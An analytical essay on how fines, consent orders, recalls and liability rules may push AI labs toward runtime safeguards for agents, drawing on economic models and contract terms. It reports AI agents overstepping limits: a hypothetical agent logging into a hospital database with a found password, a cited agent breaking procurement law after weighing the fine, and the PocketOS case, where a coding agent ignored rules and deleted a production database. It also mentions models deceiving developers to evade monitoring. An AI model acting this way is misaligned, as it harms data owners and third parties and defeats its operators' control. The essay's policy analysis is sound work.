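# How penalties on companies that deploy AI agents are likely to change safety practice at AI labs

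## What enforcement can do to a company that runs AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out itself by running code, using websites or making payments. Businesses already use agents in customer service, sales and software operations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). An agent can pay the wrong supplier or log in to somebody else's database before anyone has checked, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses one such case, the breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. Regulators have since begun to investigate companies that run agents, including some that build the underlying models.

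The effect of such enforcement on agent safety depends on whether the company changes the controls that operate while the agent is running or only the documents about them.

A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI agent to work, whether or not it built the model. A lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and it is also a deployer when it runs its own agents. Ex post enforcement is official action after a breach or a harm. The alternative is approval beforehand, which a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, relies on ex post enforcement. It requires a lab to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, but the lab does not need official approval to release the model.

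Laws differ on what it means to deploy AI. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal non-professional activity, and a "provider" as the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A lab that runs an agent only on its own computers is therefore a deployer under the EU definition, but it has not deployed the agent under California's.

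### One risk, handled with controls or with paper

Suppose a consultancy asks an agent to collect public statistics from a hospital group's website. The agent finds a staff password in an old public file, logs in to the patient database without anyone's authorisation and copies the figures from there.

A runtime safeguard is a control that acts while the agent operates. Any of these could have stopped it:

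- A permission limit. The agent can open only the addresses on a list, the patient database is not on the list, and the connection fails.
- Live monitoring. Software, often a second AI model, reads each action as the agent takes it, flags a password that the consultancy never supplied, and holds the action until a person has looked.
- Containment. The agent works on an isolated machine that holds saved copies of the public pages and has no route to the hospital's network.
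- An automatic halt. The session ends the moment the agent submits an unknown password, without waiting for a person.

Paper compliance consists of policies, assessments, certifications and notices that leave the system's behaviour unchanged. For the same risk, the consultancy could adopt a policy forbidding agents to enter systems without authorisation, commission an assessment that rates unauthorised access as a moderate risk, obtain a certificate for its access-control procedure, and post a notice warning clients that agents may behave unexpectedly. After all of this, the agent could still log in again if given the same task.

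Compliance documents can still be useful. An engineer who has to write the assessment may notice that the agent has access to the whole internet and then restrict that access, and an investigator can hold a company to a written promise. Compliance is "paper" only when the agent's behavior doesn't change, and people can establish that only by examining the system.

### The instruments and what each compels

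A company that pays a fine may keep running its agent as before if it is willing to risk another, so any pressure to add a safeguard comes from the prospect of the next fine. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules. It can also fine a provider for withholding documents, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. It must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when setting the amount.

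A consent order is a settlement that binds a company to stated duties, often for 20 years, with penalties for breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, usually relies on these orders, partly because it has only limited power to fine a first offence. They commonly require a company to run a security or privacy programme and to undergo periodic third-party assessments, which the company usually pays for. How much an order changes a running system depends on its wording. A company can meet a duty to maintain a "reasonable programme" largely with documents, but it would be harder to meet a duty to block connections to unlisted systems that way.

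Europe has a near equivalent in *Article 93*, in the same European Commission edition. A provider whose model poses a systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate it, and the Commission can make them binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets officials reopen a closed case if the provider breaks those commitments.

An order to delete data or models destroys an asset. In 2021, the FTC required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Such an order suits a company that gained from unlawful data. In the hospital example, an authority could make the consultancy delete the patient figures and any model trained on them. That would remove the gain but would not change the agent's access to the internet.

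A recall, as vehicle regulators use the term, is a legal duty to remedy a safety defect in products already in use, including by software update. It is the instrument closest to a runtime safeguard, because the remedy has to change the product. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act instead defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, and "withdrawal" as keeping it from reaching the market. Neither requires a repair. Under Article 93, the Commission can request either for a general-purpose model, and refusal is one of the grounds for a fine.

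Suspending a permit stops an activity until the authority is satisfied. California used this power against Cruise, a driverless taxi operator, in October 2023. It works only where a company needs a permit, and frontier labs mostly do not. The nearest American counterpart is a registration rule in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed, which a company of that size can treat as a filing cost. European officials have a much stronger power. Under the 2026 European Commission regulation, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie breach.

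Enforcement depends on the authority being able to find out what the agent does. The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may even have to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluation. California gives its officials less access. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting labs to design their own risk management while government bodies check the labs' claims, but the statute contains no right to test a model. Officials depend on incident reports, summaries of the labs' own risk assessments, and employees who come forward. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025)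 reported that the state's Attorney General announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which may narrow the gap somewhat.

### How large the penalties can be

Three American states have frontier AI laws, but only California's is in force. New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 7 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties, including a yearly independent audit, do not begin until 2028.

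| Law | Highest penalty | Who pursues it | Status in early December 2026 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | In force | European Commission |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | National data protection authorities | In force | GDPR, Article 83 |
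| UK consumer law | 10% of annual global turnover | CMA | In force | Lewis Silkin |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General, in court | In force | California Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General, in court | From 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General, in court | From 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

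For a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines are $300 million under the AI Act, $400 million under the GDPR and $1 billion under UK consumer law. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, so it would take 300 such penalties to match the AI Act maximum. A prosecutor could add violations together, but SB 53 has neither an overall cap nor a rule for counting them, so the total exposure is uncertain. The fixed euro amounts in the European laws hardly matter for a lab this size, since 3% of revenue exceeds €15 million once revenue passes €500 million. SB 53's penalty applies only to "large" developers, a category that starts at a similar level, $500 million in revenue.

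The trend in maximum US penalties has been mixed. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill that would allow penalties of up to $1 million per day.

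The penalty ceilings also apply to different conduct. The GDPR would apply to the consultancy's agent if the patients were European, because the agent took personal data. The CMA would have an interest only if consumers were harmed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the punishable acts fit that description. A large developer is liable in California if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own published safety framework. Illinois also penalises developers that fail to obtain the yearly audit.

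Most agent misconduct falls below SB 53's reporting threshold. A "critical safety incident" under the law generally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of over $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that secretly copied a patient database would probably not qualify.

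The part of these laws most likely to affect runtime safeguards is a lab's duty to comply with its own framework. The framework must cover risks from the lab's internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight, but in both states the lab chooses the safeguard. If the lab writes that it monitors every internal agent live and then does not, the Attorney General can sue. If it writes that it takes a risk-based approach to monitoring, the Attorney General has little to sue over. The New York State Senate text is somewhat stricter because it requires the lab to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

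### Grading what a company does in response

Fines and orders are easy to count, and say little about safety. The response of the company is what matters, and a four-level scale is enough to compare responses across industries:

- Level 0: nothing. The company pays or contests the penalty and carries on.
- Level 1: documents only. It adopts policies, assessments, certifications or notices.
- Level 2: a visible product change. Outsiders can see that the product differs, for instance because the agent now asks for confirmation before it logs in anywhere.
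- Level 3: a runtime safeguard shown by test to work. Someone has repeated the dangerous task, or close variants of it, and the safeguard has stopped the agent.

The upper levels are the hardest to tell apart. A confirmation box is visible, but users may click through it without reading, so it counts as level 2 until a test shows that it prevents the failure. A company's announcement that it has installed live monitoring is a document, so it counts as level 1 unless outsiders can see the change or there is a published test. The company may run that test itself if it publishes the method and the result, though an outside test deserves more weight. Withdrawing a product may remove the danger entirely, but it counts as level 2 because the company has not shown that it can run the product safely.

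The scale therefore measures evidence as well as conduct. It will underrate a company that has good safeguards but doesn't disclose them, which is a real possibility in security work. Assuming that every announced control works would be a worse error for a forecast, because a company under investigation has more reason to produce announcements than anything else.

### The question to forecast

Enforcement can affect labs both as deployers and as suppliers. As deployers, they are responsible for the agents they run to write code, carry out research and test new models. As suppliers, they sell models and agents to other companies, which must also answer to regulators. Lewis Silkin reports that the CMA considers a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if a third party designed or provides the agent. A retailer fined on that basis cannot retrain the model, but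 it can restrict the agent, change supplier, or press the lab for better controls and compensation. The agent's failure may therefore cost the lab money even if no regulator has named the lab, and a safeguard the lab builds into its product can protect thousands of deployers at once.

The forecasting question is how likely a frontier lab is to reach level 3 for a kind of failure within two years after a public authority takes formal ex post action over a failure of that kind by a company's AI agent. The company may be the lab itself or a customer using the lab's model.

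Formal action means a fine, a consent order or other binding commitment, a deletion order, a recall, or a suspension. A subpoena or an open investigation does not count, although either may change behaviour before any formal action. The level applies to the specific failure, so a lab that responds to an unauthorised-access case by improving its filters for harmful text stays at the same level.

Labs also build safeguards for other reasons, such as customers' demands or fear of losing control of a model, so a high probability of level 3 would not by itself show that penalties work. The effect of enforcement is the probability of level 3 within two years with formal action, minus the probability without it. If the first were 60% and the second 50%, enforcement would have added ten percentage points.

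## Economic theory: when a penalty buys a safeguard and when it buys documents

In economic models of law enforcement, such as Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an offender breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because policing also costs money, the cheapest policy for society leaves some offences undeterred.

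For a company that is deciding whether to add a runtime safeguard, the comparison becomes

c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × F

where c is the yearly cost of the safeguard, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a punishable incident without it and with it, q is the share of incidents that authorities punish, and F is the penalty. The company buys the safeguard if the inequality holds. This assumes that the company cares only about average costs and that an incident has no other consequences for it, which is rarely true, but it is a useful place to start.

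### One lab, one safeguard and one set of documents

A hypothetical lab has $40 billion in yearly turnover and a 10% chance each year that one of its agents causes a punishable incident. Live monitoring with an automatic halt would cost $60 million a year and reduce that chance to 4%. Authorities detect, prove and punish 30% of incidents. The safeguard therefore lowers the yearly chance of a penalty by 1.8 percentage points (6 × 0.3).

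If the fine is $1.2 billion, the 3% maximum in the EU AI Act, the safeguard is worth 0.018 × $1.2 billion = $21.6 million a year to the lab. It costs nearly three times that, so the lab doesn't buy it. With a single $1 million penalty under California's SB 53, the safeguard would be worth $18,000.

Now suppose the lab can spend $5 million a year on policies and an outside assessment. Neither changes the agents, so the chance of an incident stays at 10%, but the authority cuts the fine by 40% for a company that has both. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.4 × $1.2 billion = $14.4 million. This is $9.4 million more than the documents cost, so the lab buys them.

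However, if the authority could suspend the lab's agents, and a suspension would cost the lab $5 billion, the same safeguard would be worth $90 million a year and the lab would buy it.

The documents also make the safeguard less attractive, because they reduce the fine it would help avoid. After the 40% discount, the fine is $720 million and the safeguard is worth only $13 million. The table changes one input at a time. All of the inputs are invented, so the thresholds matter more than the dollar amounts.

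| Input changed | Value of safeguard, no discount for documents | Value with the 40% discount | Does the lab buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21.6m | $13.0m | No |
| Fine of 10% of turnover, the maximum in UK consumer law | $72.0m | $43.2m | Only without the discount |
| Authorities punish 85% of incidents | $61.2m | $36.7m | Only without the discount |
| Incidents three times as likely (30%, cut to 12%) | $64.8m | $38.9m | Only without the discount |
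| Safeguard costs $20m | $21.6m | $13.0m | Only without the discount |
| Safeguard prevents every incident | $36.0m | $21.6m | No |
| Halt costing $5bn instead of a fine | $90.0m | $90.0m | Yes |

Five of the changes are each enough to make the lab buy the safeguard, but with the discount for documents, only the halt still is. That is partly because the other four inputs are only just past the threshold. A larger fine would also work despite the discount, but it would have to exceed $5.6 billion, or 14% of turnover, compared with $3.3 billion without the discount. The halt works because documents do not shorten it. If the authority lifted halts on the basis of a written plan, and this cut their cost by more than a third, the lab would go back to buying only documents.

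Becker's model suggests that a government can make up for weak enforcement by imposing very large fines on the few offenders it catches. Once fines reach the legal maximum, further deterrence has to come from a higher chance of punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion with figures for a company that handles personal data in India. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion, and the joint chance of a breach and a sanction is 15%. Breaking the rules then costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies, as it would at any joint chance above 2.9%. This result is much more favourable than the one for the imaginary lab because compliance in the paper's model removes the whole risk at a low cost. A company has less reason to adopt a safeguard that stops six incidents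 in ten and costs 5% of the maximum fine.

An AI agent can also weigh a fine against the savings from breaking a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose instructions include a legal duty to buy from certified vendors. When the instructions don't mention enforcement, the agent recommends a certified vendor. When they add that enforcement is by random audit, that detection is unlikely and that the fine is $2,400, it weighs the fine against the savings and recommends the cheapest uncertified vendor. A deployer that tells its agent to obey the law may therefore not have installed a safeguard.

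From society's point of view, the lab should buy the $60 million safeguard only if an average incident does more than $1 billion of harm, because the safeguard prevents 0.06 incidents a year. A fine gives the company the right incentive if it equals the harm divided by the chance of punishment. With a 30% chance of punishment, a $1.2 billion fine is about right for incidents that do $360 million of harm and too small for incidents that do more.

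### Effort goes where the authority can measure it

The lab in the example can buy documents and a safeguard separately, but in practice the same people often produce both, and their time is limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for employment. A worker divides effort between two tasks, one that the employer can measure well and one that the employer can measure only badly. A bonus for the well-measured task draws effort towards it and away from the other. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even though the measure is good and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. The standard illustration is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who stops teaching whatever the test leaves out.

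The authority is in the same position as the employer. It can read an assessment in an afternoon, but it may have no way to observe what an agent does when it finds a stray password. Suppose an hour of an engineer's work on documents reduces the lab's expected penalty by $300, and an hour on the safeguard reduces it by $100. The lab will put the hours into documents. If the authority multiplies every fine by ten, the figures become $3,000 and $1,000, and the lab will still put documents first. Larger fines will increase the total hours, and some may go to the safeguard once the lab has run out of useful documents to write.

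A better measure of the neglected task does change the order. If the authority tested the agent by giving it the dangerous task and checking the result, an hour spent on the safeguard might become worth more than an hour spent on paperwork. Without such a measure, the model implies that the reward for paperwork should be weaker, which is an awkward recommendation for a regulator whose main power is to demand paperwork. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating easily measured tasks from the rest, so that one person does not trade them off. A lab could give the paperwork to a compliance department and leave its security engineers alone, though the two would still compete for the same budget.

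The model depends on the tasks being substitutes. Where writing the document makes the engineering easier, a reward for the document raises both.

### Leniency for compliance programmes

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives a good reason for an authority to offer a discount for compliance, which is that a plain fine can punish a company for monitoring itself. The paper starts from strict liability, under which a company pays for every offence its employees commit, however careful it was. In the paper's example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government catches each with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If the company monitors, only three employees break the law, but the records that monitoring creates raise the chance of detection to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half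 fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

Live monitoring of an AI agent has the same weakness. In the imaginary lab, it reduces incidents from 10% to 4%. If its logs also raised the share of incidents that authorities punish from 30% to 75%, the yearly chance of a penalty would be 3% with or without it, and a fine of any size would give the lab no reason to buy it. A permission limit or an isolated machine creates much less evidence about the incidents that still happen, so a fixed fine per incident should give labs more reason to choose those controls than monitoring.

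Courts could remove much of this perverse effect by presuming that missing logs would have hurt the company's case, since a company would then gain little by not keeping them. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes liability rules for harm involving AI agents, argues that missing evidence "is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging infrastructure".

Arlen and Kraakman propose two fines. A company that monitored, investigated and reported properly would still pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, which gives it a reason to prevent offences. A company that neglected those duties would pay a much larger default fine. The gap between the two fines has to be large enough that a company is better off monitoring.

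The discount in the worked example doesn't follow this design, because the lab earns it by producing documents. In the table's row for a $4 billion fine, the safeguard saves the lab $72 million a year in expected penalties when there is no discount. A 40% discount for documents lowers that saving to $43 million. If the lab could earn the same discount only by having a safeguard that passed a test, the saving would be $91 million.

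American practice already differed from the design when Arlen and Kraakman wrote. The 1991 federal Sentencing Guidelines for organisations set a default fine of two to four times a base amount and reduce it for companies that have an effective compliance programme and report their offences. For a large company, however, reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility might only halve the fine. A company that has found an offence then gains by reporting it only if the government has at least a 50% chance of finding it anyway. Arlen and Kraakman also observed that prosecutors sometimes dropped charges against companies that had good programmes and reported promptly, which leaves little penalty to encourage prevention.

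Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, doubts that such discounts can work. Courts and regulators find it hard to tell an effective programme from an ineffective one, particularly after the event, and the outward signs are "easily mimicked". A company that profits from breaking the rules can copy those signs and receive the discount. Honest companies lose too, because they must adopt the same costly programme to avoid harsh treatment when something goes wrong. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations and may use their programmes to do so, but she objects that the law rewards a programme whether or not it works.

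The disagreement is mainly about what an outsider can verify. Arlen and Kraakman concede that a duty to monitor works only as well as courts can assess monitoring, and they think courts will assess equipment such as cameras and tape recorders better than human diligence. They still expect a badly specified duty to produce some monitoring, where strict liability might produce none. AI agents should be a favourable case for them, because a tester can give an agent the same task a thousand times to see whether a new control works, which is impossible with a dishonest broker and the same client. Krawiec's objection applies fully if the authority only reads the lab's monitoring policy, but it is much weaker if the authority tests the agent.

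Labs can also game tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a model provider that pays a fee to enter a market and then earns a payoff that depends on evidence about its model. It enters if its best expected payoff exceeds the fee. The regulator wants terms under which only compliant providers enter, but providers can get round a badly designed rule by combining different kinds of evidence. This tactic is a mathematical version of the mimicry Krawiec describes, so a regulator should not let the lab choose which tests count.

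*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) adds an auditor who also responds to incentives. The paper studies machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The operator weighs the performance it would lose by unlearning against the risk of failing an audit, while the auditor weighs the fines it might collect against the cost of each inspection. An operator that fails must pay the fine and then do the unlearning anyway. This matters for agents because, when an order compels the repair as well as a fine, a company that skipped the safeguard has only postponed its cost.

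### Harm larger than the company can pay

Raising a fine or damages award beyond what a company can pay gives it no further reason to take care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that somebody with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

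Suppose that a $60 million safeguard halves the 0.1% yearly chance that a lab's agents cause $200 billion of damage. The safeguard saves society an average of $100 million a year. But a lab that can pay at most $20 billion saves an average of only $10 million a year, even if courts always hold it liable, so it does not buy the safeguard.

Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which careful companies pay nothing, reduces the problem. The safeguard would then remove the lab's liability entirely instead of halving it, so its value to the lab would double to $20 million. That is still less than the safeguard costs. But a lab that could pay $80 billion would buy the safeguard under negligence, where it is worth $80 million, and refuse it under strict liability, where it is worth $40 million. However, a court applying a negligence rule has to know what proper care is, and Krawiec disagrees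 with Arlen and Kraakman about this same difficulty.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested whether the frontier labs could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many of the start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors being willing to put in more money. The test used figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A $20 billion judgment would now be much less likely to bankrupt either of them, although a catastrophe could cost far more.

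Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main distortion and was surprised to conclude otherwise. In the article, Trout argues that Sam Altman and Elon Musk probably would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents, and gives more weight to the race for market share. Inability to pay is a more serious problem among small deployers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it in companies that sell AI legal help, many of which are young, have limited funds and could cause their users harm that far exceeds the companies' assets.

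The usual remedies are to require a minimum level of assets or compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset requirements can shut out companies whose activity would have been worthwhile, and that insurance improves care only when the insurer can observe how careful the company is. An insurer that can check an agent's permission settings can base the premium on them, but one that relies on a questionnaire takes over the lab's risk and leaves the lab with less reason to be careful.

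### What else the lab stands to lose

The worked example leaves out customers, which is its least realistic feature. A fine reaches the lab after only 30% of incidents, but customers can leave after any incident they hear about. Suppose every incident costs the lab R in lost profit, whether or not an authority acts. The safeguard is then worth 0.06 × R on top of its effect on fines. With the $1.2 billion fine, the lab buys the safeguard if R exceeds $640 million without the discount for documents, or $784 million with it.

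If R is above $1 billion, however, the lab buys the safeguard even without a fine. The fine therefore changes the lab's decision only when R is between $784 million and $1 billion, or between $640 million and $1 billion if documents earn nothing. Below that range, the fine is too weak to make the lab buy the safeguard. When a lab adds a safeguard after an investigation, the publicity alone may have been enough to prompt it.

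Reputation also protects some victims better than others. Trout argues that market pressure is weaker when an accident harms people who were not party to the sale. A customer whose files an agent deletes will probably complain and may leave. If somebody else's agent enters a hospital's database, the hospital cannot take its business elsewhere, because it was never a customer. Penalties are therefore needed more for unauthorised access to third parties' systems than for harm to customers.

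Competition discourages safeguards, since a safeguard may cost a lab sales on top of its engineering budget. If constant checks slowed the imaginary lab's agents enough, it might lose 0.5% of its turnover, or $200 million a year, to a rival. Even after subtracting the costs the lab would save by not making those sales, the loss could easily exceed the $60 million. The loss would be smaller if rivals had to add the same control.

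Managers may also weigh a penalty differently from the company. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of prevention but do not directly bear the company's liability. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may have left before any fine arrives. Personal liability penalizes that manager directly, but it is a poor replacement for corporate liability. Many American states and other countries hold a company responsible only for the crimes of its board or senior management, which can shield the company and its shareholders, according to a ProMarket account of research by Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser. Arlen and Kornhauser consider sanctions on the company necessary to make legal norms effective.

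The best argument for documents is that some controls require them. An engineer cannot limit the permissions of agents that nobody has listed. In the example, the documents would then lower the price of the safeguard, but that price would have to fall from $60 million to under $13 million before the $1.2 billion fine, with its discount, was enough to make the lab buy it. If the threat were a $5 billion halt, the lab would buy the safeguard at full price, and listing its agents would be the first stage of the work.

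### When one company builds the model and another runs it

The analysis so far assumes that one company builds the agent, runs it and pays the fine. Two recent economic models treat the lab and its customers as separate parties, and their results differ.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses how much to invest in the performance and safety of a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that then adapts the system for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety. If that minimum is weak and applies only to the specialist, the final product can end up less safe than with no rule, because the developer invests less in safety when it knows the specialist must make up any shortfall. Stronger and better placed rules avoid this and can leave both companies better off.

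In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such backfire. Tsoy models one lab and several competing customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The customers bear the cost of accidents, including fines, and the lab gains from safety only because it can charge more for access to a safer AI model. In this setting, minimum standards never reduce total investment in safety, although very strict ones may drive the lab out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The backfire is therefore possible but depends on the market, which is a reason not to assume it in a forecast.

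In Tsoy's model, higher fines raise total safety investment, but with diminishing returns. When customers do their own safety work, total investment grows in proportion to b^(1/(1+β)), where b is the penalty for accidents and β measures how quickly extra training data reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the penalty raises investment by 41% and lowers the accident rate by 29%.

In the model, as long as customers do some safety work of their own, they make the extra investment, and the lab's investment does not depend on the fine. More safety from the lab only saves customers some work, so what they will pay for it depends on the cost of that work. A higher fine makes the lab invest more only when the lab already does so much that customers have stopped investing. Even then, the lab may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it captures only part of the benefit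 in higher fees.

Tsoy's results cover everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and exclude catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the lab faces no liability or reputational loss, although an extension that makes the lab liable gives similar results. Within those limits, a fine on a retailer leads the retailer to restrict its own agent, and changes the lab's model only once retailers have stopped doing their own safety work.

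## Contracts and legal orders: how a deployer's penalty reaches the lab

In Tsoy's model, a deployer's fine reaches the lab only through the price that customers will pay for access. A real deployer that has paid a fine can also claim compensation from the lab, move to a rival, or refuse to renew its contract without better controls and logs. Victims and regulators can pursue the lab directly. The lab's potential losses depend largely on contracts that AI suppliers wrote themselves.

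### Regulators start with the deployer

In Britain, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) adds that a business may break the law if it buys an agent without checking that the supplier trained it to comply. The CMA suggests that businesses use the guidance in discussions with suppliers, which is the closest the guidance comes to putting pressure on a lab. It also advises businesses to test the agent before deployment, have a person check its decisions, and correct prompts or workflows quickly when something goes wrong. A retailer can do all of that without changing the underlying model.

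The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but it shows what the CMA expects. The CMA and Britain's regulators for finance, data protection and communications form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Ashurst's *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI* reports that all four consider agents already covered by existing law and expect businesses to adapt their governance.

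### The loss of PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Railway, a cloud company, hosted its data. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on.

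In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the database and the backups in the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and the rental companies had to do emergency manual work while customers arrived to collect cars.

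Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Both sets of rules worked only if the model followed them. A token with narrower permissions or a delay on deletion would have protected the database even if the model broke the rules.

Railway disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also had separate disaster backups and recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates the news of the recovery to 27 April.

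### Who could claim against whom

If Railway had not recovered the data, the rental companies could have sought compensation from PocketOS, to the extent their contracts allowed, and PocketOS would have sought it from its own suppliers. Crane blamed Anysphere and Railway, contacted lawyers, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article.

Crane doesn't say which plans PocketOS had, so the table uses published terms from Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and Anysphere's *Terms of Service* and *Master Services Agreement*. The *Master Services Agreement* is Anysphere's contract for business customers, and the table uses its current version, which postdates the incident.

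| Claim | What stands in the way | What the claimant could still get | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS against Railway | The customer must keep its own backups and is liable for all use of its access | For a security failing that Railway doesn't correct, the right to terminate | Railway |
| PocketOS against Anysphere, standard terms | The user accepts all risk from automatic code execution, including data loss | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Anysphere |
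| PocketOS against Anysphere, business agreement | The agreement excludes loss of data and makes the customer responsible for backups | Up to twelve months' fees for other losses, or more for gross negligence | Anysphere |
| Anysphere against Anthropic | Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", and the customer must decide when a person should review them | Up to twelve months' fees, excluding indirect losses such as lost data | Anthropic |

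Under the standard terms, a customer that had paid Anysphere $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. ConductAtlas, which monitors such terms, dates the version in force at the time of the incident to 13 January 2026 and summarises it as making users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on the AI's suggestions. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that a June 2025 update had already made users bear all risks of using the suggestions.

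A customer has a slightly better argument under the business agreement, in which Anysphere promises that the product will substantially match its documentation. Crane quotes documentation advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. If a guardrail failed to work as documented, the customer could allege that Anysphere broke its promise. The customer would still have to overcome the exclusion for lost data, which, unlike the fee cap, has no exception for gross negligence.

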